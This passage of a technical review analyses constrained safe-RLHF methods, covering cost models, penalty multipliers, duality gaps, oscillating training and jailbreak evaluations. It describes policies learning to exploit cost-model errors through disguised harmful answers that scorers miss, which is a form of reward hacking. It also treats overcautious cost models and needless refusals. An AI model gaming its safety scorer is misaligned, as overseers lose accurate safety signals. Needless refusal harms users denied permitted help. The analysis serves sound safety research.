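$$\sigma(C)\,\big(1+e^{C+0.9}\big)=1$$

and its solution is C = −0.45, exactly half the safer response's cost. The number of pairs no longer matters, and the response stays on the safe side.

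In general, the best-fitting scores never put a safe response above zero, assuming annotators don't rank an unsafe response as less harmful than a safe one. Suppose the highest-cost safe response to a prompt had a cost C above zero. In every pair that includes this response, the label term pushes C down with a strength of σ(C), which is more than 1/2. The ranking term pushes C up only when the other response is less harmful. That other response must also be safe, so its cost is no higher than C and the upward push is at most 1/2. The net push is therefore downward, and lowering C would improve the fit.

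It also assumes that training can set each score separately. In a neural network, changing the weights to fix one score moves many others, so ranking pressure could still raise some safe scores in practice. Rankings also narrow the gap between safe responses and the zero line. But the claim that the bias is structural and must grow with the number of responses doesn't apply to the published loss.

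In a second calculation, Pandit and colleagues give a safe response a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one a cost of 2.609, and get a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2 even though the order is right. But they put the safe response where Dai and colleagues' formula has the more harmful one. With the two in the correct positions, the loss is 0.44, which is small, as expected for a pair that the model ranks and classifies correctly.

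### Comparing two cost models

The stronger evidence for a bias comes from experiments by Pandit and colleagues. They built a replacement cost model by fine-tuning the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already tuned for safe conversation, using only safe/unsafe labels. They ran the original and replacement cost models on replies to 1,000 of their own test prompts, first from the Safe RLHF policy and then from their own policy. They also trained a version of the replacement on the Safe RLHF data and compared it with the original on 1,000 labelled examples from that dataset.

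| Replies scored | Cost model | Safe replies it passed | Unsafe replies it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy's | CS-RLHF | 714 | 72 |
| Safe RLHF policy's | Safe RLHF | 86 | 8 |
| CS-RLHF policy's | CS-RLHF | 842 | 56 |
| CS-RLHF policy's | Safe RLHF | 217 | 13 |
| Safe RLHF dataset (466 safe, 534 unsafe) | CS-RLHF | 444 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF dataset (466 safe, 534 unsafe) | Safe RLHF | 44 | 0 |

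The Safe RLHF cost model rejected most of the safe replies, including at least 628 in the first test, so training against it would penalize useful answers. But for a limit on harm, the number of unsafe replies accepted (last column) matters most, and the Safe RLHF model accepted fewer in all three tests.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues. On the Safe RLHF dataset, the original cost model matched the label in 57.8% of 1,000 cases, whereas Dai and colleagues measured between 84.5% and 95.6%. In Dai and colleagues' plots, the unified cost model also scored roughly half of Alpaca-7B's responses above zero and half below.

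The cutoff may explain the difference. Safe RLHF's costs are unbounded and negative for safe responses, but Pandit and colleagues list them on what looks like a scale from 0 to 1. Every listed score is above 0.58, even for an answer about passing time at the airport (0.586). If the conversion put the cutoff too low, the model would flag nearly everything and miss no unsafe replies, which is what happened on the Safe RLHF dataset. Measuring how often each model ranks an unsafe reply above a safe one doesn't require a cutoff, so it would settle whether the cutoff is responsible.

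Pandit and colleagues also created much of their test data themselves. Their dataset has about 3,680 prompt–response pairs. One expert wrote and labelled around 2,280 of them, and another 650 came from language models, 550 from the Safe RLHF data and 200 from prompts modelled on a public jailbreak benchmark. They trained on 2,500 pairs and tested on the rest, so the test data resembles the training data and follows the same labelling rule. That rule can be strict. One reply to a question about a dystopian plot suggested secret codes, hidden messages in art and encrypted communication, and was labelled "unsafe". Matching these labels perfectly would therefore show only that a cost model reproduces one team's view of harm.

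The comparison on the Safe RLHF dataset is fairer because other people supplied the labels. The new cost model got 97% right there. Its starting point may explain part of that result, since Dai and colleagues started their cost model from the original LLaMA-7B, which had no safety tuning.

XSTest is a public set of prompts that tests whether alarming words trigger needless refusals. It has 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording and 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues used each cost model to rate the Safe RLHF policy's replies, then calculated a score that gave 70% of the weight to correct results on the harmless prompts and 30% to those on the harmful ones. Their cost model scored 0.91, Safe RLHF's scored 0.07, and human reviewers' verdicts on the same replies scored 0.89.

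The gap between 0.91 and 0.07 evidently measures how many replies each cost model rated safe, which leaves open how well either one recognises harm. Safe RLHF's cost model was scored correct on only 18 of the harmless prompts and 14 of the harmful ones, about 7% of each. If flagging a reply to a harmful prompt counted as correct, a model that flags nearly every reply would do well on those prompts, so "correct" evidently means that the cost model rated the reply safe. On that reading, a cost model that rated every reply safe would get a perfect score of 1. The new cost model beat the human reviewers by rating more replies safe than they did, including at least eight replies to harmful prompts that the reviewers had not accepted.

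Pandit and colleagues kept Safe RLHF's training objective but replaced its cost model with their own. Human evaluators rated 75.3% of the resulting policy's responses safe, up from 64.0%. This suggests that the new cost model is better in practice, at least on prompts like those it was trained on.

### How training finds the scorer's mistakes

Training against a cost model that is wrong about 1% of responses can produce a policy that is harmful far more than 1% of the time. Adding a fourth response to the example shows how. This response is a disguised version of the harmful answer with the same reward of 3, but the cost model wrongly assigns it a cost of −1. The reference policy produces it 1% of the time and each of the other three 33% of the time. The table shows the best policy under a per-response rectified penalty.

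| Weight | β | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Disguised harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.1% | 11.1% | 82.3% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 23.1% | 62.7% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 23.1% | 62.8% | 0% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 35.8% | 0% | 59.3% |

The penalty reduces total harm from about 85% to 14%. But it raises the share of the disguised answer from 2.5% to 14%, because it removes the other high-reward response, whose probability shifts to the remaining responses. Raising the weight from 2 to 100 makes almost no difference. Halving β, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy, makes the disguised answer the most common response. Under the last row's settings, the cost model would detect almost no harm.

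A harmful answer scores very well if it earns a high reward and the cost model fails to penalize it. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, without any deliberate search for errors. Bai and colleagues saw the same effect with reward models in 2022, and a cost model adds a second set of errors that training can exploit.

A small average error on the reference policy's responses gives little protection against this. Let ε be the average squared error of the cost model over those responses. The average size of the error over the new policy's responses can then be as large as

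$$\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}}$$

The sum equals 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy favours responses that used to be rare. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 times, and the cost model is off by 5 on that response and correct on all others. Then ε is 0.0025. If the new policy always gives that response, the sum is 10,000 and the average error is 5.

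Pandit and colleagues use the same quantity to analyse best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and selects the one with the best score based on reward and cost. They find that their bound on the damage from scoring errors grows with N, and conclude that a larger N is not always better. For example, if 1% of replies are harmful ones that the cost model fails to detect and the reward model scores highest, best-of-10 sampling returns one of them 9.6% of the time, and best-of-100 sampling does so 63% of the time.

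Developers can limit the damage by raising β, which keeps the policy closer to responses that annotators have seen. They can also collect new labels from the latest policy, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds, so that the cost model trains on harmful responses it had scored too low. Errors that arise in the last round go uncorrected unless someone reads the final model's output, as Dai and colleagues' annotators did.

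Another option is to train several cost models and give each response the highest of their scores. If three models each missed the disguised answer 10% of the time, independently, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time. But models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincided completely, all three would still miss it 10% of the time. Using several models mainly helps with errors from randomness in training, and does little about a labelling rule that overlooks a kind of harm.

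If fine-tuning over-optimises against a cost model, the gap between the cost model's safety ratings and an outside judge's should grow. In Peng and colleagues' results, the cost model's figure for the share of safe responses was 20 points above GPT-4o's for Alpaca-7B before training, 39 points above for the Safe RLHF model, and 24 points above for their own method. This is suggestive at most, because the two measures used mostly different prompts. The gap could also have widened because safe responses were harder to train on the prompts GPT-4o judged.

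### A guarantee about the average score

High-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the 2025 method from Chittepu and colleagues, treats the sampling error carefully. Its held-out test passes a candidate model only if an upper bound on the average cost is within the threshold. With m held-out responses, the bound is

$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here c̄ is the responses' average cost, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the chance of error that the user accepts. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the candidate model's average cost is −0.1, with a standard deviation of 2.8. With 4,000 responses, the bound is about −0.04, and the model passes a threshold of 0. With 100 responses, the bound is about +0.26, and the procedure returns "No Solution Found" for the same model.

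To make a pass more likely, training applies the limit to the average cost plus K standard deviations, where one part of K depends on the training batch size and the other on the number of held-out responses. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the usual t-based margins for these parts by 4 and 2, respectively, because a candidate tends to look better on the data it was tuned on than on other data. With batches of 128, 4,000 held-out responses and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5, so a policy with a standard deviation of 2.8 would have to reach an average cost of −1.4 in training. The standard deviation term penalizes unusually low costs as well as unusually high ones.

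The procedure can return a model whose true average cost is over the limit only if the upper bound falls below that true average. The candidate model was chosen without using the held-out prompts, so this happens with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is close to true for large samples. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption that jailbreakers deliberately violate. The algorithm as printed compares raw costs with zero, so for any other threshold τ, one has to subtract τ from the costs first.

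The guarantee covers all runs of the procedure, including those that return no model, so a procedure that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy it. A procedure whose candidates were all over the limit would also satisfy it if at most one in ten passed the test, even though every model it returned would be over the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, 1,000 prompts, a threshold of 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the threshold on a large held-out set. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result is consistent with the guarantee but is only weak evidence for it. They also trained Llama3.2-3B once at each of five thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. In a comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's reply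 less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. HC-RLHF is designed to keep harm cost below the stated threshold by a margin, so some of that advantage might disappear if Safe RLHF used a stricter threshold.

A statistical test of average cost doesn't protect against wrong scores from the cost model. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a safe score of −1, a policy that always gives that answer has an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 0. The upper bound on its average cost is then −1 however many responses the test uses, so the policy passes. Adding more held-out prompts makes the estimate of average cost more precise but doesn't correct the scores.

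HC-RLHF's cost model makes this more likely because Chittepu and colleagues train it only on harmlessness rankings, without the safe/unsafe terms. Rankings don't determine where zero falls. Subtracting 5 from all three costs in the example gives −9, −7 and −1, which preserves every ranking but puts the harmful answer below the threshold. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model this way, its scores matched annotators' safety labels only 55.4% of the time. HC-RLHF can show with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but nothing in the training data links zero to what annotators consider safe.

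Developers could run the statistical test without a cost model by having people label the held-out responses and putting a bound on the share that are harmful. If annotators found no harmful responses among 4,000, the true rate on such prompts would be below 0.06% with 90% confidence. Each round of Safe RLHF used tens of thousands of labelled pairs, so 4,000 labels would be a small addition. The result would still depend on the annotators' judgement and the choice of prompts, but the model would not have been trained on these labels and so could not have learned to exploit their errors.

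Correct scores don't always prevent harm either. Pandit and colleagues report two failures of their trained model, one about disabling a tracking device without leaving traces and one about abducting a child, with letters standing in for the key words. Their cost model scored the replies 0.92 and 0.89, far above the limit of 0.4 or 0.5, but the policy still produced them.

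## Does training find the policy that the theory describes?

Training may not find this policy, because the theory allows any probability distribution over responses, while training can only adjust the weights of a neural network. The zero duality gap and the exact penalty result both depend on allowing any distribution. Training also changes the policy and the multiplier together, and they can oscillate instead of converging.

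### Where convexity fails

The problem is convex over all policies, partly because any mixture of two policies is itself a policy. Network weights do not mix this way. Averaging the weights of a network that always refuses and one that always complies does not give a network that does each half the time, and possibly no setting of the weights reproduces that mixture exactly. In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) attribute this mainly to the non-linear transformer layers in language models.

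As an extreme case, suppose a network must always give the same response, the safe answer's reward is 0.5 instead of 1, and there is no KL penalty. With a threshold of 0, the best policy within the limit always gives the safe answer. Under a linear penalty, the refusal scores 4λ, the safe answer 0.5 + 2λ and the harmful answer 3 − 4λ. The harmful answer scores highest when λ is below 3/8 and the refusal when λ is above 3/8, so no λ makes the safe answer the best choice. The highest score is smallest at λ = 3/8, where it is 1.5. The safe answer's reward is 0.5, so the duality gap is 1.

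In this example, adjusting the multiplier λ during training never produces the right policy. λ rises while the network gives harmful answers and falls while it refuses, so training swings between the two. A rectified penalty with a fixed weight does find the safe answer, but only if the weight is above 5/8. A developer who calculated the optimal multiplier of 3/8 and cautiously set the weight at 0.5 would get the harmful answer every time. Real networks can mix responses, so their gaps should be much smaller than this one.

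### Bounds on the gap

The general bound comes from Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, who studied models that minimise one average loss while keeping others under limits. They enlarged the set of functions a network can compute to include all their mixtures, and proved that the enlarged problem has no duality gap, even for some non-convex losses. They then bounded the price of going back to the network:

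$$\text{duality gap}\;\le\;(1+\lVert\lambda\rVert_1)\,M\,\nu$$

Here ν is the largest average error a network must make when imitating a mixture, and M limits how fast the losses change with the network's output. ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem, so imitation errors have a larger effect when the limits are strict.

The result assumes that some setting of the weights meets every limit by a margin of more than Mν. For non-convex losses, it also assumes that no single input has positive probability, which is false for text because prompts are strings that can repeat. That condition is unnecessary for language models because average reward and cost are linear in the policy's probabilities.

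Chen and colleagues use this linearity. They train language models to turn questions into database queries, with a reward for correct results and limits on properties such as format. With a KL penalty, their bound is

$$0\;\le\;D^*-P^*\;\le\;\big(\beta+B+B\lVert\lambda\rVert_1\big)\,\nu$$

where P* is the best value the network can reach within the limits, D* is the best value of the multiplier problem, and B is a ceiling on the size of every reward and constraint score. In the running example with β = 1, B is 4 and the relevant multiplier is about 0.34 when ν is 0.1. The gap could then be as large as 0.64, compared with a best objective value of 1.56.

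Neither group reports an estimate of ν, and Chamon and colleagues call it one of several quantities that are often hard to estimate. For the language model version, a counting argument suggests that ν is large. Chen and colleagues define ν so that, for any policy, some network comes within ν of it on every prompt, measured by summing the absolute differences between the two sets of response probabilities. This sum can't exceed 2. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(112 billion) settings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 33 trillion three-token prompts, so there are 2^(33 trillion) ways to assign each prompt a fixed "yes" or "no". Each setting of the weights can put more than half its probability on the assigned answer at every prompt for at most one of these assignments. For almost all assignments, then, every network differs from the assigned policy by at least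 1 on some prompt, so ν is at least 1.

This count assumes that the model uses the same weights for every prompt, as any deployed model does. Under that assumption, the theorem doesn't cover the experiment in the same paper. The experiment requires each property to hold in at least 95% of responses, so no policy can exceed a required rate by more than 0.05, and the feasibility assumption needs ν to be smaller than that.

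Chamon and colleagues use a much weaker definition, which only requires the network to approximate mixtures of its own functions, and only on average over the data. A large language model might do this well, and training one network to copy a random choice between two others could test it. Their proof needs nothing stronger, so I expect the language model bound to hold with this smaller ν.

Even a tiny gap tells us little about a model's harm, because it bounds the objective value. Chamon and colleagues prove that at the best multiplier, at least one of the highest-scoring models meets the limits, but other models with the same score may not. In the one-response network, the refusal and the harmful answer tie at λ = 3/8, but only the refusal is within the limit.

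### Why the policy and multiplier can circle

Even if the duality gap is zero and the right λ exists, training still has to reach it while the policy and λ are both changing. When harmful responses become common, λ rises and the policy produces fewer of them. Then λ falls, and harmful responses become more common again.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the problem with a game in which one player picks x to raise the product xy and the other picks y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of α, the usual updates are

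$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha\,x_t$$

Squaring and adding the two update equations shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step, so the players spiral outward from any starting point except the solution. With α = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), one full turn takes about 63 steps and ends 1.37 from the solution, but the average position over those steps is only about 0.06 from it.

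Many convergence proofs for multiplier methods cover the average over training rounds, not the final model. Chamon and colleagues prove that a model drawn at random from all training rounds approximately meets the limits, with an error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. For the final model, they bound only the objective value, which they note doesn't guarantee that the model is near-optimal or even approximately within the limits.

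A developer could use such a guarantee by keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each conversation, but developers deploy one model, usually the last. If the one-response network refuses in half the rounds and gives the harmful answer in the other half, its average cost over training is exactly 0, but the last model either always refuses or always gives the harmful answer.

The KL penalty in real training dampens the circling, but the product game has no such penalty. The same paper therefore adds a two-answer problem with a KL penalty (β = 0.05). The first answer has reward 1 and cost 0.7, and the second has reward 0 and cost −0.3. An average-cost limit of 0 allows the first answer at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, so the reference policy is optimal. The multiplier λ that keeps the policy there is 1, because r − λc must be equal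 for the two answers.

In the paper's plot, ordinary updates with step sizes of 0.6 diverge even here. The reason shows up in the arithmetic close to the solution. Let a be how far the policy's log-odds of giving the first answer are from their optimal value, and let b be the multiplier's distance from 1. If both updates use the previous round's values,

$$a_{t+1}=0.97\,a_t-0.6\,b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+0.126\,a_t$$

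The 0.97 is the damping from the KL penalty, which is too weak to stop the spiral from growing by about 2.3% per round. The spiral shrinks if the multiplier's step size is 0.2 instead of 0.6. It also shrinks at 0.6 if the multiplier responds to the cost of the newly updated policy instead of the previous one. Methods that adjust a multiplier therefore risk circling, but a slower multiplier can prevent it.

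### Looking one step ahead

The paper's remedy is optimistic updates, which adjust the policy and the multiplier each using a prediction of the other. Each round first computes a provisional policy and a provisional multiplier, then updates the actual policy against the provisional multiplier and the actual multiplier against the provisional policy's cost.

A simpler version replaces the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the average cost was 2 above the threshold in the last round and is 1 above it now, the corrected gradient is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The multiplier stays the same because the cost is already falling. In the product game with α = 0.1, this correction turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and after 63 steps the players are about 0.73 from the solution instead of 1.37.

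The paper proves that if training can choose any policy, the last policy and multiplier approach the optimal pair at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that some policy is strictly within the limits, and that the reference policy gives every response a probability above some minimum.

For a network, the paper proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The neighbourhood's size is an error term multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the remaining distance shrinks each round. At ρ = 0.99, the error is multiplied by up to 200. The error comes from sampling noise and numerical approximation in the policy updates, which larger batches reduce. The error term has no counterpart to ν, so the proof seems to assume that the network's policies have an optimal pair to converge to. The network in the one-response example has none, since no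 multiplier makes its safe answer the best choice.

The experiments started from the reproduction of Alpaca-7B and compared ordinary and optimistic updates, using the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic run met the safety limit with competitive reward, while the ordinary run ended less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic run scored better on both reward and cost.

These results support the theorem less than they appear to. The policy update was standard PPO, and only the multiplier's update was optimistic. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, because the researchers wanted settings aggressive enough to make ordinary updates unstable. The results show that optimism helps when the multiplier moves very fast, but not that Safe RLHF's own settings cause circling. The cost model used in training also scored the test responses.

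### A guarantee for a random draw

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* proves a result about harm for PD-DPO, a method that needs no separately trained reward or cost model. PD-DPO first trains a model with DPO on helpfulness comparisons. It then uses the difference between that model and the reference policy in place of the reward, and trains a second model for a given λ with a modified DPO loss on harmlessness comparisons.

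To update λ, the method samples responses from the second model and collects several human labels of "safe" or "unsafe" for each one. It converts the share of "unsafe" labels into a cost by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. This needs many labels per response. A refusal with a cost of −4 has a 1.8% chance of an "unsafe" label, so ten labels would all be "safe" 83% of the time, and the estimated cost would then be minus infinity.

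After K rounds, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the K it has trained. Its loss of objective value and its excess cost each include a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, plus errors from the cost estimates and from gaps in the comparison data. Cutting the 1/√K term tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many rounds, and each round trains a language model.

The proof treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response, and its error terms grow with the size of that table. Extending the proof to neural networks remains future work because the problem can then be non-convex.

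The researchers also tested two versions of the method that differ from the one they analysed. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusts the multiplier for less than an hour, using a cost model released with Safe RLHF in place of human labels. Both drop the restrictions on the policy search that the proof relies on. The experiments may show that the loss function works well, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the resulting models.

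### Can a network have hidden convexity?

Some problems that are non-convex in their parameters become convex after a change of variables, and if the change is well behaved, ordinary gradient steps can reach the global optimum. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use this hidden convexity to get a guarantee for the last policy in training. They study agents that explore an environment as evenly as possible while meeting a limit, such as one on safety costs.

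One method penalises the square of the excess over the limit and has no multiplier to adjust. If strong duality holds, the final policy is expected to be within ε of the best value and to exceed the limit by at most ε. Because the penalty is squared, its weight has to grow like 1/ε, as in the running example. The bound on the number of trial runs grows roughly like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 64.

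In a small grid world, they compared their method with a tuned multiplier method whose policies kept oscillating around the limit. Over the last 1,000 training rounds in ten runs, 92% of the policies from their method exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01, compared with 51% for the multiplier method. A developer who deployed the multiplier method's last policy would have had close to an even chance of exceeding the limit by more than 0.01.

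The hidden convexity condition has three parts. Near any parameter setting, each behaviour must correspond to exactly one setting. Small changes in behaviour must require only small changes in the parameters. From any setting, it must also be possible to adjust the parameters so that the behaviour moves slightly towards the optimal one. Wolf and colleagues verify this for a table with one adjustable number per situation and action. They fix one number in each situation, because adding the same amount to all the numbers for a situation doesn't change the behaviour.

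A language model fails the first part. In a transformer's attention layers, multiplying the weights that produce the queries by any positive number and dividing those that produce the keys by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so every setting of the weights has a continuous range of others that behave identically. The third part also fails when applied to all prompts, because a network has far fewer weights than there are prompts and responses to control.

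The weights probably don't need to be unique, as long as some small change in them moves the policy towards the optimum. This weaker condition may roughly hold on the training prompts, because large networks are flexible, but the same change could have any effect on other prompts. I know of no proof that covers language model fine-tuning, and the guarantee for exploration shouldn't be assumed to apply there.

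### Delayed costs

Safe RLHF's moving average of costs delays changes in the multiplier, and a delay can bring the circling back. In the two-answer problem, the spiral shrank at a step size of 0.6 when the multiplier responded to the newly updated policy. With the same order, but with the latest cost replaced by a moving average that gives each new batch a weight of 10%, the spiral grows near the solution unless the step size is below about 0.035.

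This limit is specific to the example and can't be applied to Safe RLHF, whose scores and updates have different scales. But the example shows that smoothing can make stable settings unstable. Developers who average over a longer period will probably need to update the multiplier more slowly, which leaves the policy over the harm limit for longer when harm begins to rise.

### When a cap is too low

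If the maximum that some methods put on λ is below the optimal multiplier, the best policy breaks the limit however long training runs.

In the two-answer problem, the optimal multiplier is 1. If the multiplier is capped at 0.9, the best policy gives the costly answer 76% of the time, although the limit is 30%. The violation is this large because β is small, which makes the policy respond strongly to small differences in score.

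A cap can also become too low during training. In the running example with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal multiplier is 0.306, so a cap of 0.4 is high enough. The table shows what happens if the policy finds a more appealing way to write the harmful answer, raising that answer's reward from 3 to 5.

| Reward of harmful answer | λ needed | λ with a cap of 0.4 | Harmful share | Average cost (limit 0) |
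|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 41% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 73% | 2.15 |

Without the cap, the harmful share in the second row would be 43% and the average cost would be 0.

The earlier ceiling on λ*, based on a policy that meets the limit comfortably, can serve as a cap that is always high enough. With the KL penalty included, the version in the optimistic primal-dual analysis is

$$\frac{2}{\xi}\Big(R_{\max}+\beta\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)$$

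where some policy beats the limit by ξ, no score is larger than R_max in size, and the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least p_min. In the running example this comes to about 2.5, eight times the multiplier needed. For a language model it can be much larger. Responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 have a p_min of at most 32,000 to the power of −100, so the logarithm is at least 1,037. With β = 0.1, ξ = 4 and R_max = 4, the cap would be at least 54.

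PD-DPO caps its multiplier at 2ρ, where ρ is another ceiling of this kind. The proof requires a known ceiling, but the researchers tune ρ by experiment, so the cap may be too low.

Capping the multiplier may change the trained network even if the cap is above the multiplier's final value. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier to stay accurate when an attacker slightly alters the images, and used a multiplier to enforce this constraint. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. When they continued training the finished model without the constraint, it lost some robustness but stayed more robust than a model trained without the constraint from the start. The early pressure from the multiplier had apparently moved the weights to a region that ordinary training doesn't reach. A cap of 1 would have been enough for the final model but would have removed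 nearly all of that early pressure.

A multiplier that ends training at its cap is a warning sign. If the average cost is also above the threshold, the cap may be too low, or the network may be unable to meet the threshold at all.

### Stopping early

Developers often save checkpoints and keep one that looks good, which can avoid the problem of circling. If the average cost over all rounds is within the limit, at least one round's policy must be within it too. In the one-response example, though, the policy within the limit refuses everything.

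Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest estimated cost also makes it look safer than it is. Suppose the limit is 0, ten checkpoints all have a true average cost of 0, and a developer estimates each cost from 128 responses, with a typical error of 0.25. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about −0.38 on average. If the true costs were all 0.2, the lowest estimate would average about −0.18, so the chosen policy would usually appear to meet the limit while breaking it. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

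## How have fixed weights and adjusted multipliers compared in experiments?

In the published comparisons, an adjusted multiplier beat a set of fixed linear weights, and a fixed rectified weight beat an adjusted multiplier. In theory, the results should be closer. With a KL penalty, a fixed linear weight equal to the optimal multiplier has the same optimal policy as the multiplier method, so a large gap between them suggests that the training runs differed in some other way.

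### Seven fixed weights and one multiplier

Dai and colleagues trained seven models on the combined score r − μc, with μ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared the answers of these models and a Safe RLHF model with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 5 or more and weights of 0.5 or less improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. The paper gives no standard errors for the win rates it plots.

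This is more than theory would predict. The best policy at a fixed weight μ maximizes average reward minus μ times average cost, minus the KL penalty. Another policy can have both a higher reward and a lower cost only if it moves further from the reference policy. If Safe RLHF beat every fixed weight on both qualities, either the runs must have differed in something besides the final weight, or GPT-4's judgements must have differed from the reward and cost scores.

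A weaker KL penalty may account for some of the helpfulness lost in the runs with large fixed weights. Because Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ, its effective KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2. The formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such division. If those runs also used β = 0.1, the two methods had the same KL coefficient at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 100 the fixed-weight run had a coefficient of 0.1, where Safe RLHF would have had about 5. The runs with large fixed weights could therefore move much further from the reference policy to lower cost.

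The seven weights are also widely spaced. In the running example with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a weight of 0.01 leaves the probability of the harmful answer at 83% and the average cost at 2.92. The next weight, 0.5, reduces the probability to 16% and the average cost to −1.91, well below the limit of 0. At weights of 2 and above, the policy refuses at least 95% of the time. The weight that meets the limit exactly, 0.306, lies between the two lowest weights, so a multiplier that reached it would seem to beat the whole sweep, even though one more fixed weight would have matched it.

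In the sweep, finding a good fixed weight by hand took several training runs, while adjusting the multiplier produced a workable weight in a single run. But the multiplier has its own settings, which Dai and colleagues changed between rounds.

### CS-RLHF's fixed rectified weight

Pandit and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about fixed weights. They used a rectified penalty on the average cost, and their main run had a weight of 20 and a limit of 0.4 or 0.5 on a cost that ranges from 0 to 1. They kept most of Safe RLHF's training setup but replaced its cost model and penalty.

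The CS-RLHF team first tested its policy and the Safe RLHF policy on 120 jailbreak prompts that neither had seen in training. The CS-RLHF policy gave 14 unsafe responses and the Safe RLHF policy gave 98. The judge was CS-RLHF's own cost model, which favours the policy trained against it and applies the team's strict labelling rule.

JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 hostile prompts in ten categories, gives better evidence because people judged the responses. They judged 17 of CS-RLHF's responses unsafe (8.5%) and 86 of Safe RLHF's (43%). CS-RLHF had fewer unsafe responses in nine categories and tied in the tenth, economic harm, where each policy gave two unsafe responses to 20 prompts. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, rated 93.5% of CS-RLHF's responses safe and 53% of Safe RLHF's. The CS-RLHF team modelled 200 of its training prompts on the benchmark, so the advantage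 could be smaller on other kinds of attack.

The team also reports that on 40 jailbreak prompts, 15% of CS-RLHF's responses were unsafe, and it gave twice as many safe responses as GPT-5. With only 40 prompts, the true unsafe rate could plausibly be between 7% and 29%.

People then compared CS-RLHF's answers side by side with those of three other methods, including SACPO and its variant P-SACPO, on 1,172 of the team's test prompts. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

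| Opponent | Quality | CS-RLHF won | Opponent won | Ties | CS-RLHF win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 602 | 503 | 67 | 54.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Harmlessness | 677 | 455 | 40 | 59.5% |
| SACPO | Helpfulness | 695 | 461 | 16 | 60.0% |
| SACPO | Harmlessness | 554 | 509 | 109 | 51.9% |
| P-SACPO | Helpfulness | 432 | 258 | 482 | 57.4% |
| P-SACPO | Harmlessness | 127 | 97 | 948 | 51.3% |

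The advantage over Safe RLHF on harmlessness is too large to be due to chance. Pandit and colleagues also call their advantage over the other methods "statistically meaningful", which holds for helpfulness but is doubtful for harmlessness. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 554 to 509 about one time in six. Against P-SACPO, the judges saw no difference in harmlessness on 81% of the prompts.

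### Separating the penalty from the cost model

CS-RLHF differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so Pandit and colleagues also trained a policy for each combination of the two. People judged all four policies on prompts from the team's own evaluation set and JailbreakBench.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
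|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified weight | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed rectified weight | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

With Safe RLHF's cost model, the fixed rectified weight raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 points on the team's prompts and 10.5 points on JailbreakBench. With the new cost model, the increases were 18.3 and 20.5 points. Replacing the cost model alone raised the share by 11.3 and 14 points. Pandit and colleagues conclude that each component helps by itself and that the two work best together.

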